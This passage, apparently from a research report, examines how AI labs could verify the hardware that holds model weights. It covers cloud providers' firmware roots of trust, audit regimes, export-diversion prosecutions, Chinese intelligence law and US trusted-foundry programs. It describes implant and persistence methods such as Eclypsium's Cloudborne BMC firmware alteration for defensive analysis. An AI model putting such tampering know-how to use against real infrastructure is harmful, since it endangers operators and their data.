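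The sanctions also changed what the laboratory had to test, because Huawei began replacing American components. By late 2019, the laboratory's first look at the redesigned products suggested that it would need much more hardware expertise to give the same confidence, which might have reduced the number of products it could cover. After Washington tightened the rules in May 2020, the NCSC advised telephone companies to stop buying some Huawei products because it doubted it could still provide enough assurance about them. In July 2020 the government announced that Huawei would be removed from Britain's 5G networks by 2027.

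A legal order followed in 2022. Parallel Parliament's *Draft Electronic Communications (Networks and Services) (Designated Vendor Directions) (Penalties) Order 2025* (2025) records that it went to 35 telecommunications companies, banned Huawei from new 5G installations and gave the companies until the end of 2023 to remove Huawei equipment from the core of their networks. According to Parallel Parliament's *Huawei* (2024), the minister Chris Bryant said in October 2024 that two deadlines remained, at the end of 2025 and the end of 2027.

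The laboratory's current status is unclear. The board doesn't seem to have published a report since June 2021. Companies House's *Cyber Security Evaluations Limited*, an entry in the official company register, showed the company as active in 2024. CorpSignals' *Cyber Security Evaluations Limited*, a commercial copy of the register, lists accounts to the end of 2024 and a routine filing in December 2025. The company could have made these filings whether its staff were still testing equipment or closing the laboratory. Older Huawei equipment remains in British networks, so there would still be equipment to test.

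### An accelerator laboratory on the same model

Money is probably the smallest obstacle. At an assumed £120,000 a year each, 40 people would cost about £5 million a year, plus the cost of a secure building and test networks. A company that spends billions on a cluster could easily pay that. Forty cleared specialists are harder to find, and the laboratory did not quite fill its budgeted posts in 2019 or 2020. In its best year it completed about one product evaluation per member of staff.

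Time would be a bigger problem. Nvidia went from announcing Blackwell to shipping Rubin in about two years, and it updates its drivers and firmware many times in between. A laboratory that took seven years to match its first program to its source code would always be examining chips that the AI labs had already replaced. A new laboratory could avoid part of this delay by making reproducible builds a condition of purchase from the start, whereas Britain tried to impose them on Huawei, whose build process had never been designed for them. Nvidia's engineering may also be much better than Huawei's was, and the laboratory would cover a handful of product lines instead of dozens.

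Britain got access to Huawei's source code because it could shut the company out of a market it wanted, yet it still took six years from the first attempt to get the full code. Customers have less leverage over Nvidia, which sells nearly everything it can make and has plenty of buyers who ask for less. Nvidia's firmware source is also among its most valuable secrets, and the company has already had one large theft. A single AI server also contains closed code from several other companies, each of which would have to agree separately.

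This method works only for software, including firmware. A tester can rebuild a program and compare hashes in minutes, but nobody can rebuild a chip from its design files and check that it matches the original. Comparing a finished chip with its layout file destroys the chip. HCSEC faced a milder version of this problem when Huawei swapped components.

HCSEC examined products that Huawei supplied for testing, so it would have missed a machine altered in transit. An AI lab that wanted to apply such a test centre's findings to its own machines would have to read the firmware from each one and compare it with the build the centre had checked.

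## What AI labs learn from cloud providers about the hardware

Most AI labs train on servers that belong to a cloud provider, so few could read the firmware from every server they use. A lab can log in to the machines, but the provider keeps the purchase records and board designs and controls physical access to the building. Most of what a lab knows about its hardware therefore comes from documents that the provider chooses to share.

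### Who owns the machines

These are the main arrangements that the developers have announced. They change often, and the list isn't complete.

| Developer | Whose machines it uses |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Microsoft's, Oracle's and CoreWeave's, with Amazon's added in November 2025 |
| Anthropic | Amazon's and Google's, with Microsoft's added in November 2025; it also plans its own sites in Texas and New York with the cloud company Fluidstack |
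| Google DeepMind | Those of its parent company, Google |
| Meta | Mostly its own, plus rented capacity |
| xAI | Its own, at sites around Memphis, Tennessee |

A lab may depend on several companies to house, supply and run its hardware. At OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, the developer Crusoe constructed the buildings, Oracle runs the servers, and Nvidia supplies the accelerators. xAI can open its own machines at any time, but it doesn't have a hyperscaler's hardware engineers.

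The lab also has to copy the weights beyond the training cluster, to wherever customers use the model. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025), Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, looked at the regions where Amazon and Google offer Anthropic's Claude models and inferred that many ordinary data centers hold the weights. He argued that a lab can't protect its weights better than its providers protect their machines.

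Using several providers generally raises the risk of theft, because a thief needs only one copy and can pick the weakest site. If each of three providers had an independent 2% chance of a serious compromise in a year, the chance of at least one compromise would be 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9%. Using several providers helps against sabotage, though, since a lab that loses one can move its work to another.

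### What Amazon, Google and Microsoft claim

Amazon designs its own server boards and a family of chips and cards called Nitro. Nitro takes over networking, storage and management from the main processor. It also checks the server's firmware before the processor starts, and a security chip on the board stops the processor from rewriting that firmware. Amazon says that none of its staff can log in to a customer's running server and read the data.

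In 2023 the British security company NCC Group published a review of Nitro that Amazon had commissioned. NCC Group found no gaps that would undermine Amazon's claims about staff access. But it reviewed the architecture, so its findings are weak evidence about any particular server, and almost no evidence about whether a factory worker altered a board before Nitro ran.

Google also designs its own boards and network equipment. It says it vets component vendors, works with them to audit the security of their parts, and tracks each machine from purchase to disposal. Its Titan chip checks the first firmware a server runs and gives the machine an identity, which helps keep unknown machines off Google's network. Google has helped publish a related open design, OpenTitan, but outsiders who study it are not studying the chips in Google's servers.

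Microsoft's equivalent is Cerberus, a chip that sits between the processor and the memory holding its firmware and blocks unauthorized changes. Microsoft published the specification through the Open Compute Project (OCP), where data-center companies share hardware designs. It then worked with AMD, Google and Nvidia to develop Caliptra, an open-source root of trust that chipmakers can build into their processors and accelerators.

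Caliptra has had the best-documented outside check of the four. Two NCC Group consultants spent 30 person-days reviewing its permanent start-up code and its firmware (NCC Group, 2023). They retested in October 2023, found one new problem, and confirmed within days that the developers had fixed everything in the report. This was a serious review of a small codebase, but it did not cover the circuits in the chips that AMD or Nvidia would later sell.

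| Claim | Has an outsider checked it? |
|---|---|
| Amazon's staff can't get into customers' servers through Nitro | Yes, but only the architecture, and Amazon paid |
| Titan checks the firmware of Google's servers | Apparently not in public |
| Cerberus protects the firmware of Microsoft's servers | Anyone can read the specification, but there seems to be no public test of the installed chips |
| Caliptra's code is sound | Yes, and the full report is public |
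| The provider audits its suppliers and checks their components | Not in public, though auditors may have sampled the paperwork |

The last claim matters most to a lab worried about interdiction, but has the least evidence. Hyperscalers are better placed than almost anyone to compare boards with a known-good reference, but none of the three publishes how many boards it opens or X-rays, how many it rejects, or whether it has ever found an implant.

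### The Open Compute firmware reviews

Cloud providers used to arrange their own audits of the devices they bought. Microsoft explained that each audit normally gave assurance only to the provider that arranged it, so other buyers of the same device learned nothing. Microsoft and Google therefore worked with OCP to create the Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement (S.A.F.E.) program, which OCP announced in October 2023.

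Under S.A.F.E., a device maker hires a security company from a list approved by the Open Compute Project (OCP). The reviewers first work out which attackers the device should resist and which parts matter most (the threat model), then examine the firmware. The maker gets a confidential report, and OCP staff list a digitally signed short version for the public beside the device on OCP's online marketplace. When the maker changes the firmware, reviewers can examine just the changes.

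The short report identifies the firmware version by its hash and lists problems that the maker hasn't fixed. A lab could compare that hash with a server's attestation report, though a lab that rents its servers would need the provider to share the attestation report.

A listing shows only that someone reviewed the device in the standard way. Devices do not pass or fail, according to NCC Group, which helped design the program and also sells the reviews, so a device with serious open problems could be listed beside one with none. The device maker also pays the reviewer, as Huawei paid for HCSEC, and has an interest in a favorable result.

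Most reviews don't cover physical attacks. IOActive (2026), another approved reviewer, describes a separate scope for them, in which testers try to extract secrets by measuring a chip's emissions or disturbing it while it runs. Ideally, the testers also read the code that describes the chip's circuits. Even a review with this scope tests only the chip's design and doesn't check the particular unit in a lab's rack.

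### What SOC 2 and ISO 27001 cover

A lab that asks its cloud provider for assurance will usually get a SOC 2 report and an ISO 27001 certificate.

SOC 2 is an accounting firm's report on a company's controls. It always covers security and can include availability, confidentiality, privacy and the accuracy of processing. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually six to twelve months. The company describes its controls, such as "staff record the serial number of every arriving server and inspect the seals," and the auditor checks a sample of the records.

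If a provider logged 10,000 deliveries, ten of which had been diverted, an auditor who read 25 entries at random would have about a 2.5% chance of picking at least one of the ten (1 − 0.999²⁵). Even then, the entry would probably look normal, because an interceptor who can reseal a box leaves the paperwork in order.

Customers can normally read a SOC 2 report only after signing a confidentiality agreement. A lab's own SOC 2 report often leaves out its cloud provider's controls, so someone assessing the lab would have to get the provider's report as well.

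ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A certificate means an accredited body found that the company identifies its risks, chooses controls to deal with them and regularly reviews the results. The 2022 edition lists 93 possible controls, one of which concerns security in the technology supply chain. A company can leave out a control if it gives a reason. The public usually sees the certificate but not the auditor's findings.

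Both are decent evidence that a provider has an orderly process for buying hardware, which would make bribing a warehouse worker harder. But neither kind of auditor opens servers to look for implants.

### What the labs promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still current in mid-November. It does not cover how Anthropic or its providers buy or check servers. The most closely related part is a recommendation for central control of outside applications and software updates.

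In the policy, Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could automate AI research or replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons. Taken literally, this would cover hardware supply, since SL4 requires hardware audits and checks on every device. But Anthropic writes of its recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It does promise to maintain or improve its current protections, which it calls ASL-3, and to fund "moonshot" research into stopping the best-resourced attackers.

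An earlier version of Anthropic's policy, quoted by Habryka, excluded "state-sponsored programs that specifically target us" from ASL-3, on the grounds that the models concerned would not add much to a state's ability to do harm. That exclusion would cover a state program to intercept the lab's servers. In May 2025 Anthropic widened its insider exclusion from the most sophisticated insiders working for a state to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. It argued that ASL-3 was mainly about large numbers of ordinary users getting around a model's safeguards, and that few employees could steal the weights.

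Version 3.4 no longer classifies attackers as in or out of scope, and the older exclusions appear only in its change log. Anthropic promises only to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections, so they presumably still aren't meant to stop a targeted state operation.

Habryka's dispute with Anthropic was about whether a cloud provider's staff count as insiders. Anthropic had promised protection against corporate espionage teams in its older policy. Habryka argued that such a team at Amazon, Google or Microsoft could get the weights if a senior executive approved, because it would have unlimited physical access. He estimated a roughly 6% chance that any of the three would think an attempt worth the risk in the next year. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, replied that the ASL-3 protections applied equally in cloud environments, but that he couldn't discuss particular partners.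 Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, said Habryka's scenario was outside the policy's scope. He later explained that he meant people with authorized access to the weights, and that he thought Anthropic was well protected against provider staff with only physical access to the machines.

The argument was about theft by a rival company, but a foreign intelligence service could recruit the same technician without the executive's approval. Outsiders can't tell whether Clinton was right, because the evidence is in contracts and security documents that neither Anthropic nor its providers publish.

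Anthropic's most specific public statement on buying hardware is in its non-binding plans from October 2024. Anthropic said it would get "employee endpoints," meaning laptops and similar devices, directly from vetted manufacturers to secure the chain of custody. For software, it planned to require provenance records and have outside red teams simulate supply-chain attacks. It described no equivalent measures for servers or hardware implants.

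Anthropic now also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which must describe its security measures. It may redact details to meet contractual obligations to other companies, and those details could easily include what a cloud provider has told it about hardware. In some circumstances outside reviewers must see a nearly complete version, but the policy asks for expertise in dangerous AI capabilities, not hardware. A separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, covers the protection of weights, and Anthropic says it serves as its compliance framework for SB 53, California's AI safety law.

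OpenAI and Google DeepMind have been no more specific in public. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set general security standards for models with "High" capability and left those for the "Critical" level to be written later. In a 2024 post on securing AI infrastructure, OpenAI said it wanted data centers to develop better supply-chain verification, which suggests that it didn't consider the existing methods good enough. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, matches dangerous capabilities to RAND's security levels, up to SL4 for models that could automate AI research. Google DeepMind's cloud provider is its parent company, so its security staff can presumably see evidence that Anthropic or OpenAI would have to negotiate for.

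### What one tenant can leave for the next

A bare-metal server is a physical machine that a cloud company rents to one customer at a time. In 2019 Eclypsium rented one from IBM's SoftLayer cloud to test whether a customer could leave something behind in it. Its report, *The Missing Security Primer for Bare Metal Cloud Services* (2019), calls the weakness it found Cloudborne.

The researchers knew that SoftLayer used Supermicro servers with vulnerable BMCs. They rented one, noted its serial number, changed one harmless bit in the BMC's firmware, added a user account to the BMC and returned the server. Then they rented more servers until they got the same one back. IBM's cleaning process had deleted the extra account, but the altered firmware remained. An attacker could have used the same method to spy on every later renter.

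IBM admitted that someone with access to a rented server could overwrite its BMC firmware, Tech Monitor reported. IBM rated the problem as low severity, which Eclypsium disputed, and said it would reinstall the factory firmware on every BMC before giving the server to a new customer. Eclypsium's John Loucaides told Data Center Knowledge that any cloud provider could have the same problem. TechRadar quotes Eclypsium as saying it chose IBM's SoftLayer partly for convenience.

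Eclypsium's demonstration is seven years old, and the company did not report finding a real implant. A lab that is the first tenant of a newly built cluster has no previous renter to worry about, though it may still get replacement servers from a shared pool or rent extra machines for a few weeks. Reinstalling the firmware may not remove an implant, since one like iLOBleed can fake the upgrade, so a careful provider would write the memory chip from outside the BMC.

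In colocation, several companies rent space for their own servers in one facility and share its power, cooling and network connections. A 2026 article excerpted by the Drudge Retort, a news aggregator, warns that American AI companies could be training models one rack away from Chinese firms that are bound by China's intelligence laws. A tenant or contractor could plant a listening device or swap in an altered part during routine maintenance. Flaws in shared management or cooling systems could also let one tenant interfere with another.

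The excerpt gives no example of a tenant tampering with a neighbor's rack. According to its figures, colocation accounts for more than 90% of public data centers but about a fifth of the world's computing capacity, and the biggest training clusters generally have buildings to themselves. The argument applies better to the smaller sites where a lab might run trained models for nearby customers. Any of those sites may hold a full copy of the weights.

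### Are labs safer with hyperscalers?

A hyperscaler has several advantages over a lab that buys its own servers. It employs specialists in firmware and chip design, whom a lab would struggle to hire in any number. Its orders are large enough that a supplier will accept security requirements it would refuse from a smaller customer. It designs its own boards, so it has the reference files that an ordinary buyer lacks, and its fleet is large enough for an unusual unit to stand out. A spy also finds it harder to pick out one lab's machines if the provider assigns servers to customers only after delivery. This last advantage largely disappears when a provider builds a whole site for one lab, as Oracle did at Abilene.

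But the lab loses access to the evidence. It can't photograph a board or pull a suspicious unit for destructive testing, and it usually can't read the BMC's memory. Even a university would have trouble buying a custom chip such as Amazon's Trainium or Google's TPU to take apart. The provider is the lab's best source of warning about an implant, but it might not report one it found, because it would have commercial and perhaps legal reasons to keep quiet.

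Relying on a few providers also concentrates risk. Amazon and Microsoft each serve both OpenAI and Anthropic, so a flaw in Amazon's Nitro update system, for example, could expose both labs at once. *Data Center Security* (2026), advice to data-center owners from the American law firm WilmerHale, warns about redundant sites that share a vendor or firmware, and two labs on one cloud are in a similar position.

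The disagreement depends on how good the providers' unpublished checks are. If Amazon inspects boards at random and compares them with its designs, most labs would be better off on its servers than on their own. If it mostly relies on supplier paperwork, its scale adds little protection against a careful interceptor and makes it a more valuable target. Hyperscalers probably check hardware better than most labs would because they have the staff and the reference designs, but this is inferred from their capabilities, not from published results.

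A lab can ask for more before it signs. WilmerHale recommends contracts that require suppliers to disclose where equipment comes from, provide bills of materials and report incidents, and that preserve the buyer's right to audit, test and replace. It also recommends agreeing in advance whether the owner, operator, cloud provider or tenant keeps the evidence after an incident. A lab could also negotiate the right to choose a few servers at random each quarter, without notice, and have its own specialists take them apart. Losing a few machines is trivial in a contract worth billions, so the provider would probably object more to letting outsiders study its boards.

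## Server assembly and components made abroad

If a lab won the right to take apart a few of its provider's servers each quarter, its specialists would find parts from about a dozen countries, with many of the more ordinary parts coming from China. The cloud provider or server maker has a contract with the company that assembled the rack, but usually not with the factories that supplied that company.

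### One rack by country

Nvidia's Blackwell rack connects 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in one liquid-cooled system, according to the *Business* chapter of Nvidia's annual report. Nvidia owns no chip factories. Its sustainability report for fiscal 2026 lists TSMC and Samsung as makers of its silicon and SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung as memory suppliers. Its assemblers include Hon Hai (Foxconn), Wistron and Fabrinet. Nvidia describes its supply chain as mainly in Asia.

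Outsiders' information about boards, optics, power and cooling comes mostly from suppliers' announcements and the trade press, so those rows are less certain. The suppliers can also change from one order to the next.

| Part | Main suppliers | Where they make it | Made in China? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU and CPU silicon | TSMC | Taiwan, with some Blackwell wafers from Arizona since late 2025 | No |
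| Packaging the GPU with its memory | TSMC and partners | Taiwan | No |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix (roughly 60% of the market in mid-2025), Micron, Samsung | South Korea, Japan, Taiwan | No |
| Flash storage and ordinary memory | Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron, Kioxia | South Korea, Japan, Singapore, Taiwan, China | Some, in Korean-owned plants |
| BMC chips | Aspeed (about 70% of the market) | Taiwan | No |
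| Circuit boards | Victory Giant, WUS, Unimicron and others | China, Taiwan, Thailand | Often |
| Optical modules | Innolight, Eoptolink, Coherent, Fabrinet | China, Thailand, Malaysia | Often |
| Power supplies | Delta, Lite-On, Megmeet | Thailand, Taiwan, China | Some |
| Cold plates and pumps | Asia Vital Components, Auras, Vertiv | Taiwan, Vietnam, China, United States | Some |
| Final assembly | Hon Hai, Quanta, Wistron, Supermicro | Taiwan, Mexico, United States | Rarely, for American buyers |

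China makes more than half of the world's circuit boards by value, and the United States makes about 4%. Two Chinese companies, Innolight and Eoptolink, are among the three largest makers of optical modules. But the chips that do the arithmetic, the memory that holds the weights and the chip that runs the BMC come from outside China.

The Chinese-made parts differ in what an attacker could do with them. A factory that makes bare boards controls only the wiring, and another factory usually solders on the components. An optical module carries all the traffic on its cable and has a small controller with its own firmware, but it would need another device's help to get data out of the building, and encryption between servers would leave it little to read. Power supplies and cooling units are better suited to sabotage. WilmerHale describes an attack in October 2026 on the refrigeration controllers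 of hundreds of French supermarkets, which raised temperatures until the affected stores had to throw out stock. Those attackers targeted equipment already in use. An attacker does not need to tamper with a cooling controller at the factory if its remote access is open.

A country-of-origin label is little help in tracing a product's components and firmware. Under American customs rules, it generally names the last country where the product went through a "substantial transformation," so a power unit marked as Thai could run firmware written in Shenzhen. WilmerHale recommends establishing where a critical system's equipment, firmware and software are designed, manufactured, assembled, programmed, updated and serviced. Even for a single pump controller, each of these steps could happen in a different country.

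Sales records are misleading too. NVIDIA's *Segment Information* estimates that 76% of the company's fiscal 2026 data center revenue from customers headquartered in Taiwan was for end customers in the United States and Europe. So the company that takes delivery of an accelerator is often a Taiwanese manufacturer, and the lab that will use it may be two or three contracts away.

### Why an audit ends early

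A contract binds only the companies that sign it. A lab can require its server maker to disclose suppliers and admit inspectors, and the server maker can promise to ask the same of Foxconn. Foxconn can ask its power-supply vendor, which buys controllers from a fourth company and firmware from a fifth. If the firmware company refuses, the lab has no contract to enforce against it. The number of suppliers also grows quickly with each tier. If every company had 30 direct suppliers and none overlapped, the first tier would have 30 companies, the second 900 and the third 27,000. Many suppliers overlap, so the real totals are smaller, but they are still far more than any tester could visit.

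The suppliers also have ordinary commercial reasons to say no. If a module maker reveals who makes its lasers, its customer may buy them directly. Firmware source is a trade secret, and a competitor's product may be on the next production line. So customers generally visit by appointment, under a confidentiality agreement, and see what the factory has prepared for them.

Deep tracing can work, and Nvidia does it for minerals. Nvidia reports that 100% of the suppliers it asked answered its questions about where their gold, tantalum, tungsten and tin came from, though this doesn't show that the answers were honest. Industry groups also arrange independent audits of the smelters. American law requires companies to report on these minerals, and most of the ore has to pass through a limited number of smelters, so auditors can concentrate on those. Firmware has no similar point where auditors can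 concentrate. BMC chips come close because one company sells most of them, and a group of large buyers could reasonably pay for continuous outside audits of that company. Those audits wouldn't cover the thousands of small suppliers, but they would cover a part with control over the whole server.

Governments also have trouble getting information from server makers. Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry said in November 2026 that Supermicro had given only limited cooperation to its investigation of possible false declarations about server purchases. Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion* reports that Singapore had to ask the US Justice Department and the FBI repeatedly for help. Supermicro replied that it had been responsive. A private tester has no police powers, so it shouldn't expect much cooperation from a board factory in Guangdong.

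### Chinese law on intelligence and software flaws

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work and to keep secret what they learn about it. It also lets the intelligence agencies request that help. On a plain reading, an agency could ask a Chinese optics maker to alter the modules in one order, and the company could not refuse or warn the customer.

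Investigating companies inside China has also become riskier. In March 2023 the authorities raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American due-diligence firm, and detained five local employees. They later fined the firm for conducting unapproved surveys. A few weeks after the raid, China broadened its counter-espionage law to cover documents and data "related to national security and interests" as well as state secrets. An auditor could break this law by trying to find out who really owns a component supplier, and the auditor's Chinese staff would face the consequences.

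China's rules on software flaws matter even if no supplier tampers with its products. Since September 2021, companies that make network products in China have had to report any vulnerability they find in those products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of it. Researchers may not publish the details before a fix is ready unless they have official approval, and they may not give unpublished details to foreign organizations other than the product's maker. The rules also require the maker to fix the flaw promptly and inform affected users, which is good practice anywhere. The ministry may therefore know about a flaw in a module's firmware weeks before the lab does. A 2023 Atlantic Council report argued that the ministry's reports reach the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency.

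The ministry enforces its expectations. An engineer at Alibaba's cloud business found the Log4j flaw in late 2021, and Alibaba told the American foundation that maintains the software. The ministry then suspended a cooperation agreement with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company hadn't promptly reported the flaw to the ministry.

Chinese officials reject the charge. The foreign ministry has repeatedly said that China does not ask companies to collect data abroad in violation of local law, and the intelligence law requires the agencies to act lawfully and respect the rights of individuals and organizations. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, said he would refuse any request for customers' data, and Huawei obtained an opinion from a Chinese law firm that no law requires it to install backdoors. Officials also correctly point out that the best-documented interceptions of network equipment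 are American.

I find the reply about refusal unconvincing because a company that wanted to refuse would need a court willing to rule against the security services, and China's courts answer to the Communist Party.

The law is still weak evidence about any particular supplier, since its text would be the same whether the agencies had approached every board maker in the country or none. It does make a supplier's promise less reliable, because the government can secretly overrule it. American agencies can also secretly compel companies to hand over data, so Chinese and European buyers can raise a similar objection to American suppliers.

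### How far counterfeits travel

One of the fake Cisco switches that F-Secure took apart bypassed Cisco's start-up check through what F-Secure believed was a previously unknown flaw. The buyer noticed nothing wrong until an update stopped the switch from working.

An American prosecution shows the same thing on a much larger scale. Onur Aksoy of Florida ran at least 19 companies and many Amazon and eBay shops that sold counterfeit Cisco equipment from China and Hong Kong. Much of it was older or discarded equipment that counterfeiters had relabeled as newer models, adding pirated software and sometimes extra components to get past Cisco's checks. Customs officers seized about 180 shipments between 2014 and 2022, and Cisco sent him seven letters telling him to stop. He answered at least two, through his lawyer, with forged documents. The business took in more than $100 million before the government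 shut it down, and in May 2024 a judge sentenced Aksoy to six and a half years in prison.

By then his equipment was in hospitals, schools and military systems, including some that support F-15, F-18 and F-22 fighter jets. Prosecutors did not claim that any of it contained a spying implant. But equipment with unauthorized parts on the board, sold through online shops, had passed buyers' inspections and entered sensitive American networks.

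Counterfeit switches, cables, optical modules and power supplies would be easier to pass off than a counterfeit accelerator, because they only have to work, while a lab would soon notice that an accelerator was slow. Osborne warns that counterfeit chips are entering global distribution channels. A lab that buys only from the manufacturer or its authorized dealers avoids most of this risk, though its repair contractor may be less strict when a failed part needs urgent replacement.

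### Dummy servers and a hair dryer

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged three people with conspiring to divert AI servers to China without the required export licenses. Two worked for a server maker that is unnamed in the charges but is plainly Supermicro. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder, board member and senior vice president, and Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang managed sales in Taiwan. The third, Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, was an outside broker.

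The U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, alleges in *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* that a company in Southeast Asia ordered about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 and claimed to be their final user. The manufacturer allegedly assembled many of them in the United States and shipped them through Taiwan, and a logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them on to China. At least $510 million worth allegedly went that way in a few weeks of April and May 2025, which would be about 1,700 servers at an assumed $300,000 each.

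The defendants allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of non-working dummy servers to deceive the manufacturer's compliance team, which audited customers. Before an inspection by the US Department of Commerce, security cameras recorded Sun and another broker loosening serial-number labels with a hair dryer and moving them onto the dummies.

| Charge against all three in March 2026 | Maximum sentence |
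|---|---|
| Conspiring to violate the Export Control Reform Act | 20 years |
| Conspiring to smuggle goods from the United States | 5 years |
| Conspiring to defraud the United States | 5 years |

Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, the three conspiracies and a further one to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that his sentencing is set for September 2027, that Liaw has pleaded not guilty and that Chang is a fugitive. The charges against Liaw and Chang therefore remain unproven. The same article gives 2 November as the date of Liaw's trial, but this appears to be out of date, because *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena* (Rubenfeld, 2026) reported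 in June that the trial had moved to March 2027. Supermicro is not a defendant. After an independent review, it said in August that its current senior management had not known of the scheme, according to UA.News' *In the US, Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case*.

Nobody has alleged that these servers were altered. The sellers wanted money and the buyers wanted working machines. The case matters to an AI lab because, if the charges are right, all the ordinary custody evidence was false: the customer's declaration, the delivery records, the serial numbers and the machines on the warehouse floor. One of the manufacturer's own directors is among those accused of falsifying it. There was also enough warning of the inspections for somebody to prepare.

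A Taiwanese case suggests the method wasn't unique. UDN's *涉轉賣高階伺服器案…法院昨開庭 被告否認犯罪、檢控隱匿* reports that prosecutors in Keelung charged eight people in August 2026 over 130 Supermicro servers with Nvidia B300 chips. Staff from Nvidia and Supermicro had visited the site where the buyer was supposed to install them. Prosecutors say a manager at Nvidia's Taiwan branch knew the rented space was too small for 130 servers and that the buyer had passed off a price quotation as a lease, but hid this from the inspectors. The plan failed when customs officials demanded an export permit for the last 56 servers and someone submitted false documents to get it. One defendant, who works for the company that provided the space, denies the charges and compares the company's role to a landlord's.

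Shipping papers are even easier to falsify. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) describes a smuggler whose paperwork listed Nvidia H100 and H200 chips as adapters and computer servers.

Checks on the machines would have been harder to fool than checks on labels. An inspector who switched on a few of the dummy servers would have found that they didn't work. Better still, the manufacturer could record the public key of every accelerator it ships, and an auditor could use remote attestation to confirm that the accelerators in the warehouse are the ones the manufacturer sold.

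### Moving assembly to the United States or Mexico

Nvidia says it is expanding its supply chain into the United States and Latin America. In April 2025 it announced plans to build AI systems with Foxconn in Houston and Wistron in Fort Worth, and that October Nvidia and TSMC showed the first Blackwell wafer made in Arizona. Foxconn has been expanding its AI server plants in Mexico, which was already one of the largest sources of servers for American buyers. Some servers were already being assembled in the United States before these announcements, including many of those diverted in the Manhattan case.

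A server rack assembled in Texas still consists largely of imported parts. When TSMC showed its Arizona wafer, the advanced packaging that joins a GPU to its memory was still done in Taiwan, and Amkor, an American packaging company, did not expect to start production at its new Arizona plant until 2028. The high-bandwidth memory comes from Asia, as do most of the boards, optics and power supplies.

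Domestic assembly removes some opportunities for tampering. A foreign service can't use its own police and laws to get access to the integration line, or intercept the finished rack at a foreign port. Integrating the machines near the data center also shortens the trip during which the rack carries the buyer's name. For a lab worried about China, though, the gain over assembly in Taiwan or Mexico is smaller than it sounds, because Beijing doesn't govern either place and would already need a recruited insider there.

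Moving final assembly to the United States does little to protect the other stages of production. An attacker can still alter the chip design, the firmware source, a board made in Guangdong, a vendor's update or a spare part, and can recruit a technician in Texas as well as in Taiwan. Also moving the soldering of boards would do more, because factory staff could then compare each imported bare board with its design files before adding components. American bans on named suppliers cover some of the remaining imports, but only those from suppliers already under suspicion.

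The place of assembly also matters to buyers who worry about the US government. As far as the published NSA files show, the agency intercepted American equipment leaving the United States, and some recent shipments of AI servers reportedly carried American trackers. An American lab may not consider its own government a threat, but a lab in Paris or Abu Dhabi that buys servers assembled in Texas has to decide whether the US government is a threat to it.

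## US trusted-supplier and supply-chain risk programs

The US government buys chips and computers from the same global industry as the AI labs, and it has worried about tampering for longer. It accredits some suppliers, tests some products and bans some companies. Accreditation covers a factory's staff and procedures, while testing covers only the items examined. Officials with legal authority can ban a supplier they consider too risky even if nobody has ever altered one of its products.

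### Accrediting factories

In the early 2000s chip production was moving to Asia, and the Pentagon wanted a US plant to make the custom chips in its weapons. In 2004 it and the NSA arranged for IBM, which then ran advanced chip plants in Vermont and New York, to be their Trusted Foundry. The Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA), a Pentagon agency, later accredited other firms as Trusted Suppliers. An archived page of the Trusted Foundry Program gives a total of 49 and recommends the program to officials who fear "backdoor access or other deliberate mischief." By 2024 there were 83, according to Chen and Shen's *US DoD authorizes 83 domestic firms; Taiwan chipmakers seek indirect orders*.

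DMEA accredits companies for specific stages of chip production. The Trusted Foundry Program's *Accredited Suppliers* (2017) lists a California firm for design, packaging and testing, and a Vermont plant for making wafers and the masks that carry the circuit pattern. A chip counts as trusted from start to finish only if an accredited company handles every stage. Accreditation makes it harder for a foreign intelligence service to get someone into the factory, but it covers the site, its staff and its handling of designs, so it is indirect evidence about any particular chip.

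The program's main weakness is that it lost access to the most advanced manufacturing. In 2015 IBM transferred its chip plants to GlobalFoundries, owned by Abu Dhabi's state investment fund. That year Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), warned that the Pentagon's dependence on one supplier for its most advanced trusted chips had left its future access uncertain. In 2018 GlobalFoundries stopped developing a 7-nanometer process. An official quoted in Ameya360's *U.S. Paves Roads to Trusted Fabs*, a repost of an older trade article, said that most 14-nanometer production was in the United States but that none of the plants was "within our trust barrier today."

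DMEA has since accredited one of those plants, the GlobalFoundries factory in Malta, New York (Shen, *US DoD accredits GF advanced fab in New York*). In October 2024 it also accredited a former IBM plant in East Fishkill (I-Connect007, *onsemi East Fishkill Fab Accredited as Trusted Foundry by Department of Defense*, 2024). But Malta's most advanced process is 12 nanometers, several generations behind the one TSMC uses for Nvidia's Blackwell. Intel may eventually fill the gap, since the Commerce Department awarded it up to $3 billion in 2024 to make advanced chips securely for the Pentagon.

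In August 2018, the Pentagon's inspector general reported that Air Force Space Command had not ensured that custom chips for its strategic systems came from accredited suppliers.

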